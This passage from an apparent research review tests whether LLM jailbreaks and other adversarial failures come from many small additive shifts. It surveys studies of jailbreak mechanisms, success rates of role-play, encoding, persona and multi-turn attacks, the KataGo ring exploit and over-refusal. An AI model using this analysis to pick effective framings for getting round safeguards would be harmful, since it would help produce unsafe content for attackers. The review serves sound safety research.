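Several papers explain the effect of examples as a change in belief. On this view, the model weighs two ways of responding, safe and harmful, and each example is evidence about which one the text calls for. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) applies this to prompts that combine text and images. If $\lambda$ is the initial probability of the harmful mode and $d_1, \dots, d_k$ are the examples, Bayes' theorem gives

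$$\log \frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid d_1, \dots, d_k)}{P(\text{safe} \mid d_1, \dots, d_k)} = \log \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{p(d_i \mid \text{harmful})}{p(d_i \mid \text{safe})}.$$

Safety training makes the first term strongly negative, and each harmful example adds to the sum. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, the first term is about −6.9, so 14 examples that each add 0.5 are enough to make the sum positive.

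This simple sum assumes that the examples are independent. The paper therefore adds a correction for redundancy, which gives similar examples less weight.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also works with log-odds, but derives a discount from the power law. If the $n$th example adds $A\,n^{-\alpha}$, then $N$ examples add roughly

$$\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}.$$

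With $\alpha = 0.5$, an attacker needs four times as many examples to double the total. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) instead assumes that every example causes the same update and derives the learning curve from that assumption. Models with different assumptions about the individual pushes can produce similar curves over a limited range, so a good fit is only weak evidence for either model.

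Of the jailbreaks discussed so far, many-shot attacks come closest to the additive account, because the prompt contains many separate pieces that all push the same way. In the belief models, however, every piece updates the same belief, so many triggers in the prompt may produce a change with few parts inside the model.

### Do different attacks move the same total?

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a shift in activations that different types of jailbreak share. For each type, they averaged the change it caused in a model's middle-layer activations over 282 requests. In the four models easiest to jailbreak, these average shifts, or jailbreak vectors, all pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Vectors for an unsuccessful attack (translation into Italian) and for an unrelated concept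 (happiness) were much less similar to the rest.

They then reran attacks that had succeeded, subtracting a jailbreak vector while the model read the prompt and replied. The table shows how many attacks still succeeded, averaged over the vectors and types of attack. For the third column, the researchers first removed the part of each vector along a harmfulness direction, which they had found by comparing harmful and harmless requests.

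| Model | Jailbreak vector | Without the harmfulness part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

A vector from one type of attack could usually undo the others, and in three of the four models, much of its effect came from the harmfulness part. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery take this as a sign of a common mechanism. But in a sum, any sufficiently large push towards refusal would undo any attack, whatever had lowered the total. So the result is better evidence that the attacks affect a common outcome than that they share a cause. Subtracting the vectors was also a strong enough push to lower Qwen's scores on a test of general knowledge by 16 percentage points.

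Attacks that lowered the harmfulness signal more were not reliably more successful. Asking for the answer as a poem was among the attacks that lowered it most, but in Vicuna 13B it worked only 33% of the time, the second-lowest rate among 13 effective attacks. If refusal depended only on this signal, the largest reductions should have produced the most jailbreaks. Other contributions must also matter, such as those that push the model towards following instructions.

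In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) found that attacks had much less in common. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether each attempt would succeed. On types of attack they had been trained on, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three of five models and at least 70% in the other two. On types they had not been trained on, their average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many did worse than guessing.

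They also used the probes to steer the models. Non-linear probes changed compliance more than linear ones did, which suggests that a weighted sum of activations misses part of what makes a jailbreak succeed. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers could tune the non-linear interventions in more ways.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery measured the average effect of an attack, whereas Kirch and colleagues looked for differences between attempts that succeeded and those that failed. Suppose the margin is 6, and two types of attack both lower it by 5 through the same mechanism. Success then depends on the remaining 1, which could come from a role-play instruction in one type and an unusual format in the other. The average shifts would look alike, but a probe trained on one type could fail on the other.

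This would reconcile the findings, though neither study tested it. The additive account still has a problem. If the final total were easy to read from the activations, a probe should have learned to read it and then worked on unfamiliar attacks too.

### Six changes that restore a refusal

Kumar and Ahuja looked for the causes of individual jailbreaks. Their method, LOCA, starts with a successful jailbreak and the plain request that the model refused. It uses a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into features. Each step resets one feature at one token to its value in the plain request. LOCA uses a linear approximation to choose the reset that should bring the probabilities for the first word closest to those of the refusal. It then recalculates and repeats until the model's first word matches the refusal's.

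In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes in an early layer were enough on average. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, Qwen 3 8B about ten and Gemma 2 2B about 12. Two earlier methods, which choose all their changes at the start, usually failed even with 20.

These numbers are small compared with the thousands of features available at each token, but LOCA looks for the fewest changes that restore a refusal, and the attack may have made many more. Suppose the margin is 3 and an attack lowers it by 4 through 200 changes. Six of these lower it by 0.2 each, and the other 194 lower it by a total of 2.8. Reversing only the six large changes raises the margin from −1 to 0.2, and the model refuses again.

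It's also unclear whether LOCA reverses what the attack did. Kumar and Ahuja had to match each token of the jailbreak with one from the plain request, and random matching worked about as well as more careful methods. They suggest this is because most tokens in the plain request carry a similar safety signal, so copying from any of them helps.

In one jailbreak that Kumar and Ahuja examined closely, two changes in a middle layer were enough. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature for requests to write code. In an earlier layer, it took five changes, and the last strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmless questions. The researchers think they probably misunderstood that feature.

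LOCA also provides evidence about additivity. Over 28,000 changes in Llama, the linear predictions correlated at 0.81 with the actual effects, though the errors were larger in the earliest layer tested. The effect of each change was therefore fairly predictable from the model's current state. But in Gemma 2 2B, LOCA did worse when it chose all the changes in advance than when it recalculated after each one, which suggests that one change alters the effects of the next. Part of this could come from the measure, because LOCA tracks probabilities, which don't change in proportion to the logits.

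### An exact sum for any network

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, derive a sum that is exact for small changes to the input. They treat the prompt as a list of numbers $X$ that an attacker can change gradually. Let $\varphi(X)$ be a score for answering instead of refusing, and let $g$ be its gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each input number. They assume that only changes within some set of directions, $U$, affect how harmful the model takes the request to be. Removing the part of the gradient that lies in $U$ leaves the refusal-escape direction:

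$$R = g - P_U\,g,$$

where $P_U\,g$ is the part of $g$ that lies in $U$. A small change along $R$ moves the model towards answering without changing how it interprets the request.

The chain rule of calculus computes $g$ by working backwards from the output through each operation in the model. At every step, Chen and colleagues separate the part that the model's reading of harm explains from the rest. Some of the explained part can leak into the rest as it passes through an operation. They trace every leak back to the input and add them up by type:

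$$R = S_{\text{norm}} + S_{\text{attention}} + S_{\text{MLP}} + S_{\text{residual}} + S_{\text{terminal}}.$$

The first four terms come from normalisation, attention, the MLP layers and the residual connections. The terminal term comes from the part of the final answer-or-refuse direction that the model's reading of harm doesn't explain.

This looks like strong support for the additive account, but any differentiable model has such a sum, including an untrained one. Consider a model whose output is the product of two inputs, $f = x_1 x_2$. For small changes,

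$$df = x_2\,dx_1 + x_1\,dx_2,$$

which is an exact sum of two contributions. Now start with both inputs at 0. Raising either one to 1 does nothing, but raising both raises the output to 1. These are two edits that work only together, which is evidence against additivity, even though the sum for small changes is exact at every point.

We can calculate the effect of a large change by adding up the effects of many small ones, but each input's share of the total then depends on the path taken. In the example, each input gets half the credit if both rise together, but $x_2$ gets all of it if $x_1$ rises first. Chen and colleagues follow a straight line from the harmful prompt to the jailbreak, filling the missing positions in the shorter text with blank tokens. Another path could divide the same total differently.

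Chen and colleagues applied the method to five attacks on five models, with 100 pairs of prompts for each combination. The terminal term contributed most consistently to the shift towards answering, while the other terms varied much more between cases. Many prompts became successful jailbreaks within the first 5% of the route. They conclude that jailbreaks mostly exploit influences on the answer that bypass the model's reading of harm.

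That conclusion depends heavily on how the reading of harm was defined, which was as a single direction, the gradient of the answer-or-refuse score on the plain request. This direction is zero at the blank positions, so whatever an attack writes there counts as leaving the reading of harm unchanged. It is therefore unsurprising that the refusal-escape direction accounted for nearly all of the shift.

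The paper also proves that training can't completely remove these directions if removing them would conflict with how the attention and MLP layers must behave on harmless requests. It does not prove that real models meet this condition.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare successful jailbreaks with failed attempts and harmless rewrites, and to test whether suppressing individual terms makes attacks less successful. To test additivity as well, they would have to suppress several terms together.

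## Which adversarial failures does the additive account not fit?

Every wrong output meets the flip condition, so the additive account explains a failure only if many separate shifts caused it and outweighed any safeguard that responded. Some attacks fit this requirement poorly, such as Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool only one network, and the push to eight attention heads that stopped Llama 3 8B from refusing. Other failures more clearly don't meet it.

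### A faulty rule in Go programs

In the board game Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It uses a neural network to estimate who is winning and searches possible continuations before each move.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at better than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacking program loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

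| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo's search combines the network's estimates for many future positions, so a long search should cancel most small errors that vary from position to position. Searching longer helped only a little here, probably because the network makes the same mistake in every position that contains the ring.

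David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested a cause in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer can pass information only between neighbouring points. Wu thinks it learned to count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a branching group, but in a ring the total can return to stones it has already passed, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and judges the ring safer than it is. Large rings of this kind probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training did little to correct this method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right.

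Some evidence supports Wu's explanation. Editing the position to break the ring usually removes the misjudgement, even if the group inside stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The network's activations differed strongly in only a few channels of one layer, and later training on ring positions changed those channels in a similar way.

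The failure doesn't fit the additive account, even though the suspected rule adds up small numbers. If the 30 stones of a ring each contributed separately to the error, removing one should reduce it by about a thirtieth. Instead, opening the ring removes the error, so the stones matter only in combination. Treating the whole ring as a single large contribution would give up the claim that the contributions are many and small. As one would expect from a faulty rule, the errors also appear in positions that Wu set up by hand and in three other Go programs besides KataGo, and they persist through changes that leave the ring closed.

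Attempts to repair the rule have had limited success. KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original attack almost stopped working. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against a version from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained another attacker that won 56% against a version from May 2024, although KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also tested two other repairs at that level of search:

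- They trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the earlier attackers, but the final attacker won 42% of games against it.
- They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can pass information across the whole board at once. A retrained attacker won 78% of games.

The transformer's defeat counts against the idea that convolutions cause the weakness, though a transformer could also learn a way of counting that fails on rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains against itself and so rarely meets a strategy it wouldn't choose. Rarity alone doesn't explain the weakness, because in the nine-round experiment the defender played 18% of its training games against a ring attacker. The attacks that still worked differed in details that hardly matter to a human player, such as the size of the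 ring and the stones inside it. The defender had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

### Safeguards that never respond

Encoded requests are a clear example of mismatched generalization, because a model may be able to read them without having learned to refuse them. When Wei and colleagues encoded 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34%, up from 3% without the encoding, and Claude v1.3 to 38%, up from 0%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, because it couldn't read the encoding.

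The additive account could describe a missing push towards refusal as a contribution that has shifted to zero, but then it would cover every failure to refuse. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' activations, so they couldn't check directly whether the safeguard had responded.

Their results for combined attacks are closer to what a sum would predict. Three simple attacks, one of them the encoding, succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of the requests to Claude v1.3. Used together, they succeeded on 66%. Even if the separate attacks had worked on different requests, they would have covered only about 53%, so at least four of the 32 requests needed the combination. Pushes that are too weak alone but exceed the margin together would produce this result. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests another explanation for compound attacks, that each added technique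 takes the prompt further from anything safety training covered, and success rates can't distinguish the two explanations.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces which features contributed to Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply in one partly successful jailbreak. The prompt disguised the name of a weapon as a word puzzle. Several groups of features each raised the probability of part of the name, and together they produced it, but the model never combined the parts into the concept of a weapon. The features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal when someone asks the question plainly, therefore did not activate.

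The first word of the answer came from a sum of separate contributions, but the failure to refuse did not, because the push towards refusal was missing rather than outweighed. Even after the model had written the name, the two most relevant features that Lindsey and colleagues found reached only about 30% and 10% of their levels for the plain request. When the researchers artificially activated a feature for making the weapon, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse immediately. Strengthening features that respond to any mention of the weapon's name raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%. The model lacked a specific connection between the weapon and the request to make it, and more evidence about the weapon did not make up for its absence.

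The next part of the reply does show competing pressures. Once the model had restated the request in its own words, the features for making the weapon rose to roughly 80% of their usual level. The model could then refuse or finish its sentence, and the probability of switching to a refusal was only about 5%. It gave some information, then refused at the start of the next sentence. A safeguard was active but outweighed until the sentence ended, as the additive account requires. But part of the mechanism seems to run through attention, which the tracing method doesn't capture, so we don't know how many contributions there were on each side.

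Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a simpler disguise for the same word. The model seemed to refuse more often than for the plain request, although the researchers had expected the disguise to bring it partway towards complying. It even refused a harmless question about detecting the weapon. The additive account can explain this if unusual spelling adds its own push towards refusal. Claude v1.3 similarly refused a harmless request wrapped in a role-play attack. But the additive account doesn't predict whether a disguise will push towards or away from refusal, and the researchers could not trace where the push in their example came from.

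### Attacks that depend on skill

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another, in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse. Each attacker could adapt its prompts over up to 25 attempts, and the researchers used the best result from four attack methods on 50 harmful requests. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

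More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell rapidly once the target was more capable than the attacker. If $a$ and $t$ are the test scores of the attacker and the target, and logit means log-odds, the median fit across targets was

$$\text{logit}(\text{success rate}) = 1.73\,\big[\text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t)\big] - 0.79.$$

For an attacker that scores 62%, this gives a success rate of about 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that scores 62%, and 9% against one that scores 80%.

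If each phrase in a prompt shifted the margin by the same amount in every model, more capable attackers would succeed more often because they would find better combinations of phrases, but the target's capability would make no difference. The additive account can explain why success falls as targets become more capable only if more capable models have larger margins or each phrase shifts their margin less.

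More safety training could enlarge the margin without changing how the cues add up. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their test scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training, so capability is not the only factor. Alternatively, a more capable model may detect the purpose behind a persuasive story, which would weaken every phrase in it at once, so the cues would no longer act independently. Testing the same fixed prompts on weaker and stronger models, and measuring the margin in each, would help distinguish these explanations.

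Capability can also increase vulnerability. In Wei and colleagues' tests, one role-play attack succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4, but the success rate for encoded requests rose from 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 34% on GPT-4. A more capable model may be harder to persuade, but it can understand more of the input formats that safety training didn't cover. This is a good reason to treat persuasion and mismatched generalization as different failures, even though both reduce the same margin.

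### Geometric explanations of altered images

Some explanations of altered images concern the distance between an image and the nearest error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, related this distance to how often random noise causes a mistake. In a linear classifier with margin $m$ and a weight vector of length $\|w\|$, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel shifts the score by a typical amount $\sigma\|w\|$. The error rate under noise is therefore $\mu = \Phi(-m/(\sigma\|w\|))$, and the nearest error lies at distance $d = m/\|w\|$. Together these give

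$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times the length of the change an attacker needs. Networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet roughly followed the formula relating error rate to distance, so their adversarial examples are no closer than expected from their error rates under noise.

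This restates the linear argument, so it is not an alternative to the additive account. It supports the claim that small pixel changes add up, but not that many of them matter, because the formula is the same whether the length $\|w\|$ comes from one large weight or from thousands of small ones.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) poses more of a challenge to the additive account because its theorem covers every classifier, including those that don't sum small contributions. The task is to tell which of two concentric spheres in $n$ dimensions a point lies on. If a model misclassifies a small constant fraction of the points, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so in high dimensions almost every point is close to an error. A model can therefore become much more robust on this task only by making fewer ordinary errors. *From Approximation to Emergence*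 (2026) notes that real images don't spread evenly over a sphere, so such results don't prove that robust image classification is impossible. Image classifiers also don't seem to be at this limit, since adversarial training makes them much more robust while slightly increasing their ordinary errors.

The boundary tilting theory of Tanay and Griffin differs from the additive account mainly in the cause it proposes. In their analysis, a linear classifier with little regularisation (a penalty on complexity) overfits its training data by tilting its boundary, which creates strong adversarial examples. Heavy regularisation moves the classifier towards a simple comparison with the average image of each class and minimises the problem. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also removes the tilt. In the artificial task of Tsipras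 and colleagues, removing it reduces accuracy because the weak signals that make the classifier fragile do help predict the class, whereas accuracy should not be lower if tilting were only overfitting.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found evidence that attacks use directions in which ordinary images don't vary. They designed a visual task with a known correct boundary between classes. Ordinary errors were mostly close to that boundary, but adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere. When they restricted attacks to images that the task could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%. This result fits boundary tilting, but it also fits a sum of many faint patterns, since such patterns barely change ordinary images either.

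In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli measured the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those whose sets had fewer dimensions were more robust, but even the most robust networks had sets with about 250. The researchers argue that a set this large comes close to every image, which makes adversarial examples unavoidable.

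High dimension is compatible with the additive account, because the images that a simple weighted sum scores above a threshold also fill a region with the full number of dimensions. It is also uncertain whether high dimension causes fragility or results from it. The researchers produced their sample images by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. A fragile network needs only a small change, so its samples may keep most of the dimensions of the original noise. In that case, the high dimension would partly be a consequence of fragility.

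## Does the account predict which safety behaviours are easiest to flip?

If the additive account is right, we should be able to predict which of a model's safety behaviours will flip first. The account's flip condition is that the attacker's leverage is greater than the behaviour's margin, so we can't rank behaviours from fragile to robust by margin alone.

Suppose a model refuses one kind of request by a margin of 8, and an attacker can change 40 cues in the prompt, each worth up to 0.3. The attacker's leverage is $40 \times 0.3 = 12$, which exceeds the margin, so the refusal flips. The model refuses another kind of request by a margin of only 5, but the attacker can change just 10 such cues there. The leverage is 3, so that refusal holds. Comparing only the margins would wrongly suggest that the second refusal is easier to flip. The relevant measure is the ratio of leverage to margin,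 which is 1.5 for the first refusal and 0.6 for the second.

An attacker can change any cue that the attack doesn't need to keep. A request for particular information has to convey what it asks for, but the attacker can vary its tone, its format and the role it gives the model. Behaviours that depend on such surface cues should therefore be fragile. Behaviours with thin margins should be fragile too, provided attackers have similar leverage over each of them. Within a single behaviour, the evidence that thinner margins mean more fragility is weak, since the strength of the refusal signal barely predicted which of Ball and colleagues' reworded requests would resist a jailbreak.

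Behaviours that depend on the same small set of components should fail together, because an attack that disables those components removes their contribution to each behaviour's margin. Such joint failures would also be evidence against separate triggering. However, a behaviour can be protected when all the cues act through the same few components. If all 40 cues work by weakening one component, and that component supplies only 6 of the margin of 8, the cues together can't reduce the margin by more than 6.

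### Eleven kinds of harm under attack

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They sent each request first in plain form, then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. An automated judge decided which responses were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe responses, averaged over the eight systems and the 11 techniques the researchers analysed.

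| Kind of harm | Plain request | Under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
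| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Unsafe-response rates for the different kinds of harm span almost 19 percentage points for plain requests but only eight under attack. The simplest additive model, in which attacks add the same amount to the log-odds of an unsafe response for every kind of harm, doesn't produce this narrowing. The overall rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 0.61 in log-odds. Adding 0.61 to every category would raise violent crimes from 1.56% to only 2.8% and sexual content from 20.31% to about 32%, but both ended up near 17%.

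Safeguards against violent crimes may have weakened so much because a model's extra caution about violence acts through the small set of shared refusal features that Yeo and colleagues found. If so, an attack that weakens those features also removes the extra caution. Maple and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the attacks stop systems from recognizing the request, so refusal rates have the furthest to fall for the harms that systems refuse most often.

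Uneven leverage could have much the same effect without any shared passage. Suppose the attacks overwhelm every margin in 15% of cases and do nothing in the rest. The rate for violent crimes would rise to about 16%, close to the measured rate. But the rate for sexual content would rise to about 32%, so a second effect must have kept the measured rate below that.

The second effect probably comes from systems that gave fewer unsafe responses to the rewritten requests than to the plain ones, as Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 did. Maple and colleagues can't yet say whether these systems recognized the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or gave answers that confused the judge. If a system refused anything resembling a jailbreak, whatever the topic, its rate of unsafe responses would fall most for the harms it often answered when asked plainly.

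The averages therefore combine two very different groups. The three smallest systems became about 21 points less safe on average, while subtracting them from the overall result shows that the five larger ones hardly changed. The small systems alone might share a weak point, but the published rates for each kind of harm pool all eight systems, so they can't be used to check this.

The choice of prompts also affects the comparison. Maple and colleagues started from about 12,000 requests and kept only those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 systems. Within each kind of harm, they ranked the remaining requests by how many systems had responded safely, and two people chose 24 of the top 75. This screening favours requests that most systems refuse but a few answer, so it probably makes the margins more alike than they would be in a random sample. With 24 requests for each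 kind of harm, the baseline rates are also imprecise. For example, the 1.56% rate for violent crimes is based on three unsafe responses out of 192.

Errors by the judge could make the categories look even more alike than they are. On responses that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that rate a perfectly safe system would score 37.9%, well above every rate in the table, so the judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark itself. But if it wrongly flagged even 10% of safe responses under attack and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones, the true rates would run from 6.5% for child sexual exploitation to 17.2% for intellectual property. The highest rate would then be more than two and a half times the lowest, compared with about one and a half times in the table.

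The benchmark gives clearer evidence about surface cues. Role-play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrapped the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text did so only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, compared with 11.08% for plain requests. If refusal in these systems depended mainly on spelling or particular words, altering those should have worked better. Changing the framing seems to help an attacker more than changing the spelling. However, some systems may have failed to read the encoded requests.

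### Other studies rank the harms differently

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, found much larger differences between kinds of harm. They attacked Llama 2 7B with 520 harmful requests and one jailbreak method. They then changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, by adding descriptions of five personalities. The attack succeeded on 1.54% of requests without a personality and on 53.85% when the system prompt described a conscientious person.

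A request counted as blocked if the attack failed in all six conditions. 67% of the 12 requests for terrorist content and 60% of the ten involving child endangerment stayed blocked, compared with 12% of the 162 requests for malicious software. With only 12 requests, the true rate for terrorist content could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. Even 35% is well above the rate for malicious software, so the difference is probably real for this model and this attack. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models may differ.

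In the MLCommons benchmark, the attacks reduced the differences between kinds of harm. Here, adding a personality to the same attack increased them. The rule about leverage and margin fits both results. If leverage is far below every margin, nothing flips, and if it is far above every margin, everything does. Differences in margin show up only between these extremes. But neither team measured the leverage, so the rule could have explained almost any pattern after the fact.

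One result from Park and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the additive account. On a smaller set of 50 requests, the conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%, but a different attack stayed at 16%. If the system prompt reduced the margin by a fixed amount, it should have helped both attacks, unless the requests on which the second attack still failed were all far from flipping. If they weren't, the system prompt's effect depends on which attack it is combined with, and the two effects don't simply add.

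*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) produced another ranking, using conversations of two to six turns with five models. Attacks succeeded at least 79% of the time in categories such as phishing, computer intrusion, risky medical or financial advice, and child abuse. The rate was as low as 60% in categories involving manipulation and the risks of interacting with AI. Child abuse was among the most vulnerable categories here, but child sexual exploitation had the lowest rate under attack in the MLCommons benchmark, and child endangerment was among the most protected categories in Llama 2.

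Song and colleagues' selection method partly explains the high rates and the narrow range. They kept conversations that had often succeeded against a group of models, and rewrote promising ones that had succeeded against only some. This removed many of the failures that would show which categories are robust. The automated judges were also inconsistent. On responses from one model, two judges agreed in 91% of cases involving financial theft and economic crime, but in only 22% of those involving unlicensed legal or governance advice.

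Song and colleagues also looked at the five categories in which single messages succeeded least often. Six-turn conversations succeeded more often in all five, by as much as 44.8%. Like the MLCommons results, this suggests that low success with one kind of attack is weak evidence about success with another. But success rates in categories chosen for their low scores would tend to rise on a second measurement anyway, and different programs wrote the single messages and the conversations.

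Two confounders affect all three rankings. The first is the amount of safety training. Developers probably train models more heavily to refuse requests about terrorism than requests about defamation, and more training could both widen the margin and teach the model to recognize more rewordings. A category's robustness would then reflect how much training it received, which is consistent with any explanation of jailbreaks.

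The second is vagueness. A request for malicious software can look much like ordinary programming, so the model has less reason to refuse it and the judge has more room to disagree about the answer. The scoring rules also differ by kind of harm. For most kinds, Maple and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if it treated the harmful act as acceptable or gave practical help with it. For privacy and sexual content, they counted only practical help. For child sexual exploitation, they also applied stricter scrutiny, with no exemption for fiction.

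### Several kinds of refusal in one model

Comparing behaviours within one model avoids some of these problems because the architecture and tools are the same. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion.

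Removing one direction from the activations was enough to stop the models from refusing harmful requests, and removing more had little further effect. But refusals that followed from a general instruction often survived even the removal of five directions. If behaviours that depend on fewer directions are more fragile, safety refusals should be easier to flip than instructed ones.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Wang and colleagues found the two sets of directions in different ways. For safety refusals, they compared harmful requests with harmless ones. For instructed refusals, they compared refusing and helpful replies to the same question, so those directions may represent the style of a reply rather than the decision to refuse. They also removed the directions inside the model, which an attacker who controls only the prompt can't do.

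*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned safety, while others were replies to requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer or needed abilities the model lacked. The paper also included over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because it sounds alarming.

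If the additive account is right, over-refusal should be among the easiest behaviours to flip. It depends on a surface cue, such as the word "kill", which can be replaced with "close" without changing the question. The margin in favour of refusal is probably also small, since nothing else in the request supports refusing. If over-refusal and genuine safety refusals also share a pathway, the two should increase and decrease together.

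Joad and colleagues' results support the idea that different kinds of refusal work through a shared mechanism. The 11 kinds they studied had different directions, with typical cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B. Yet adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly all requests, harmful or harmless. The directions mainly changed the wording of the refusals, which ranged from legal warnings to short expressions of confusion. When the researchers removed the main safety direction, over-refusal fell almost to zero and safety refusals collapsed, but the models still turned down 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

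Another of their measurements is hard to reconcile with this. On a pool of refused harmful requests, removing the main safety direction flipped only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma 2. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal flipped 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. Both results suggest that the kinds of refusal share something, but only the earlier one suggests that the main safety direction captures it.

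A simple defence gives further evidence that refusals of harmful and harmless requests move together. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, placed one example of an attack and a refusal before each prompt, choosing the example that best protected each model. With these examples, the models also answered fewer harmless requests, 41% instead of 73%, according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases. Harmful answers to new attacks fell by about as much as unnecessary refusals rose.

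One extra push towards refusal would have this effect in a sum, because it raises the total for harmful and harmless requests alike. A single component that controls all refusals would have the same effect. Testing whether over-refusals flip first would require measuring how many small changes it takes to reverse an over-refusal and a genuine refusal in the same model, which none of these experiments did.

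### Admitting ignorance and holding to a correct answer

A model also protects the user when it says it doesn't know an answer instead of inventing one. Lindsey et al. (2025) traced this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku to a default of declining to answer questions about a person, which a familiar name switches off. The name may wrongly switch off the default when the model recognises it but doesn't know the particular fact.

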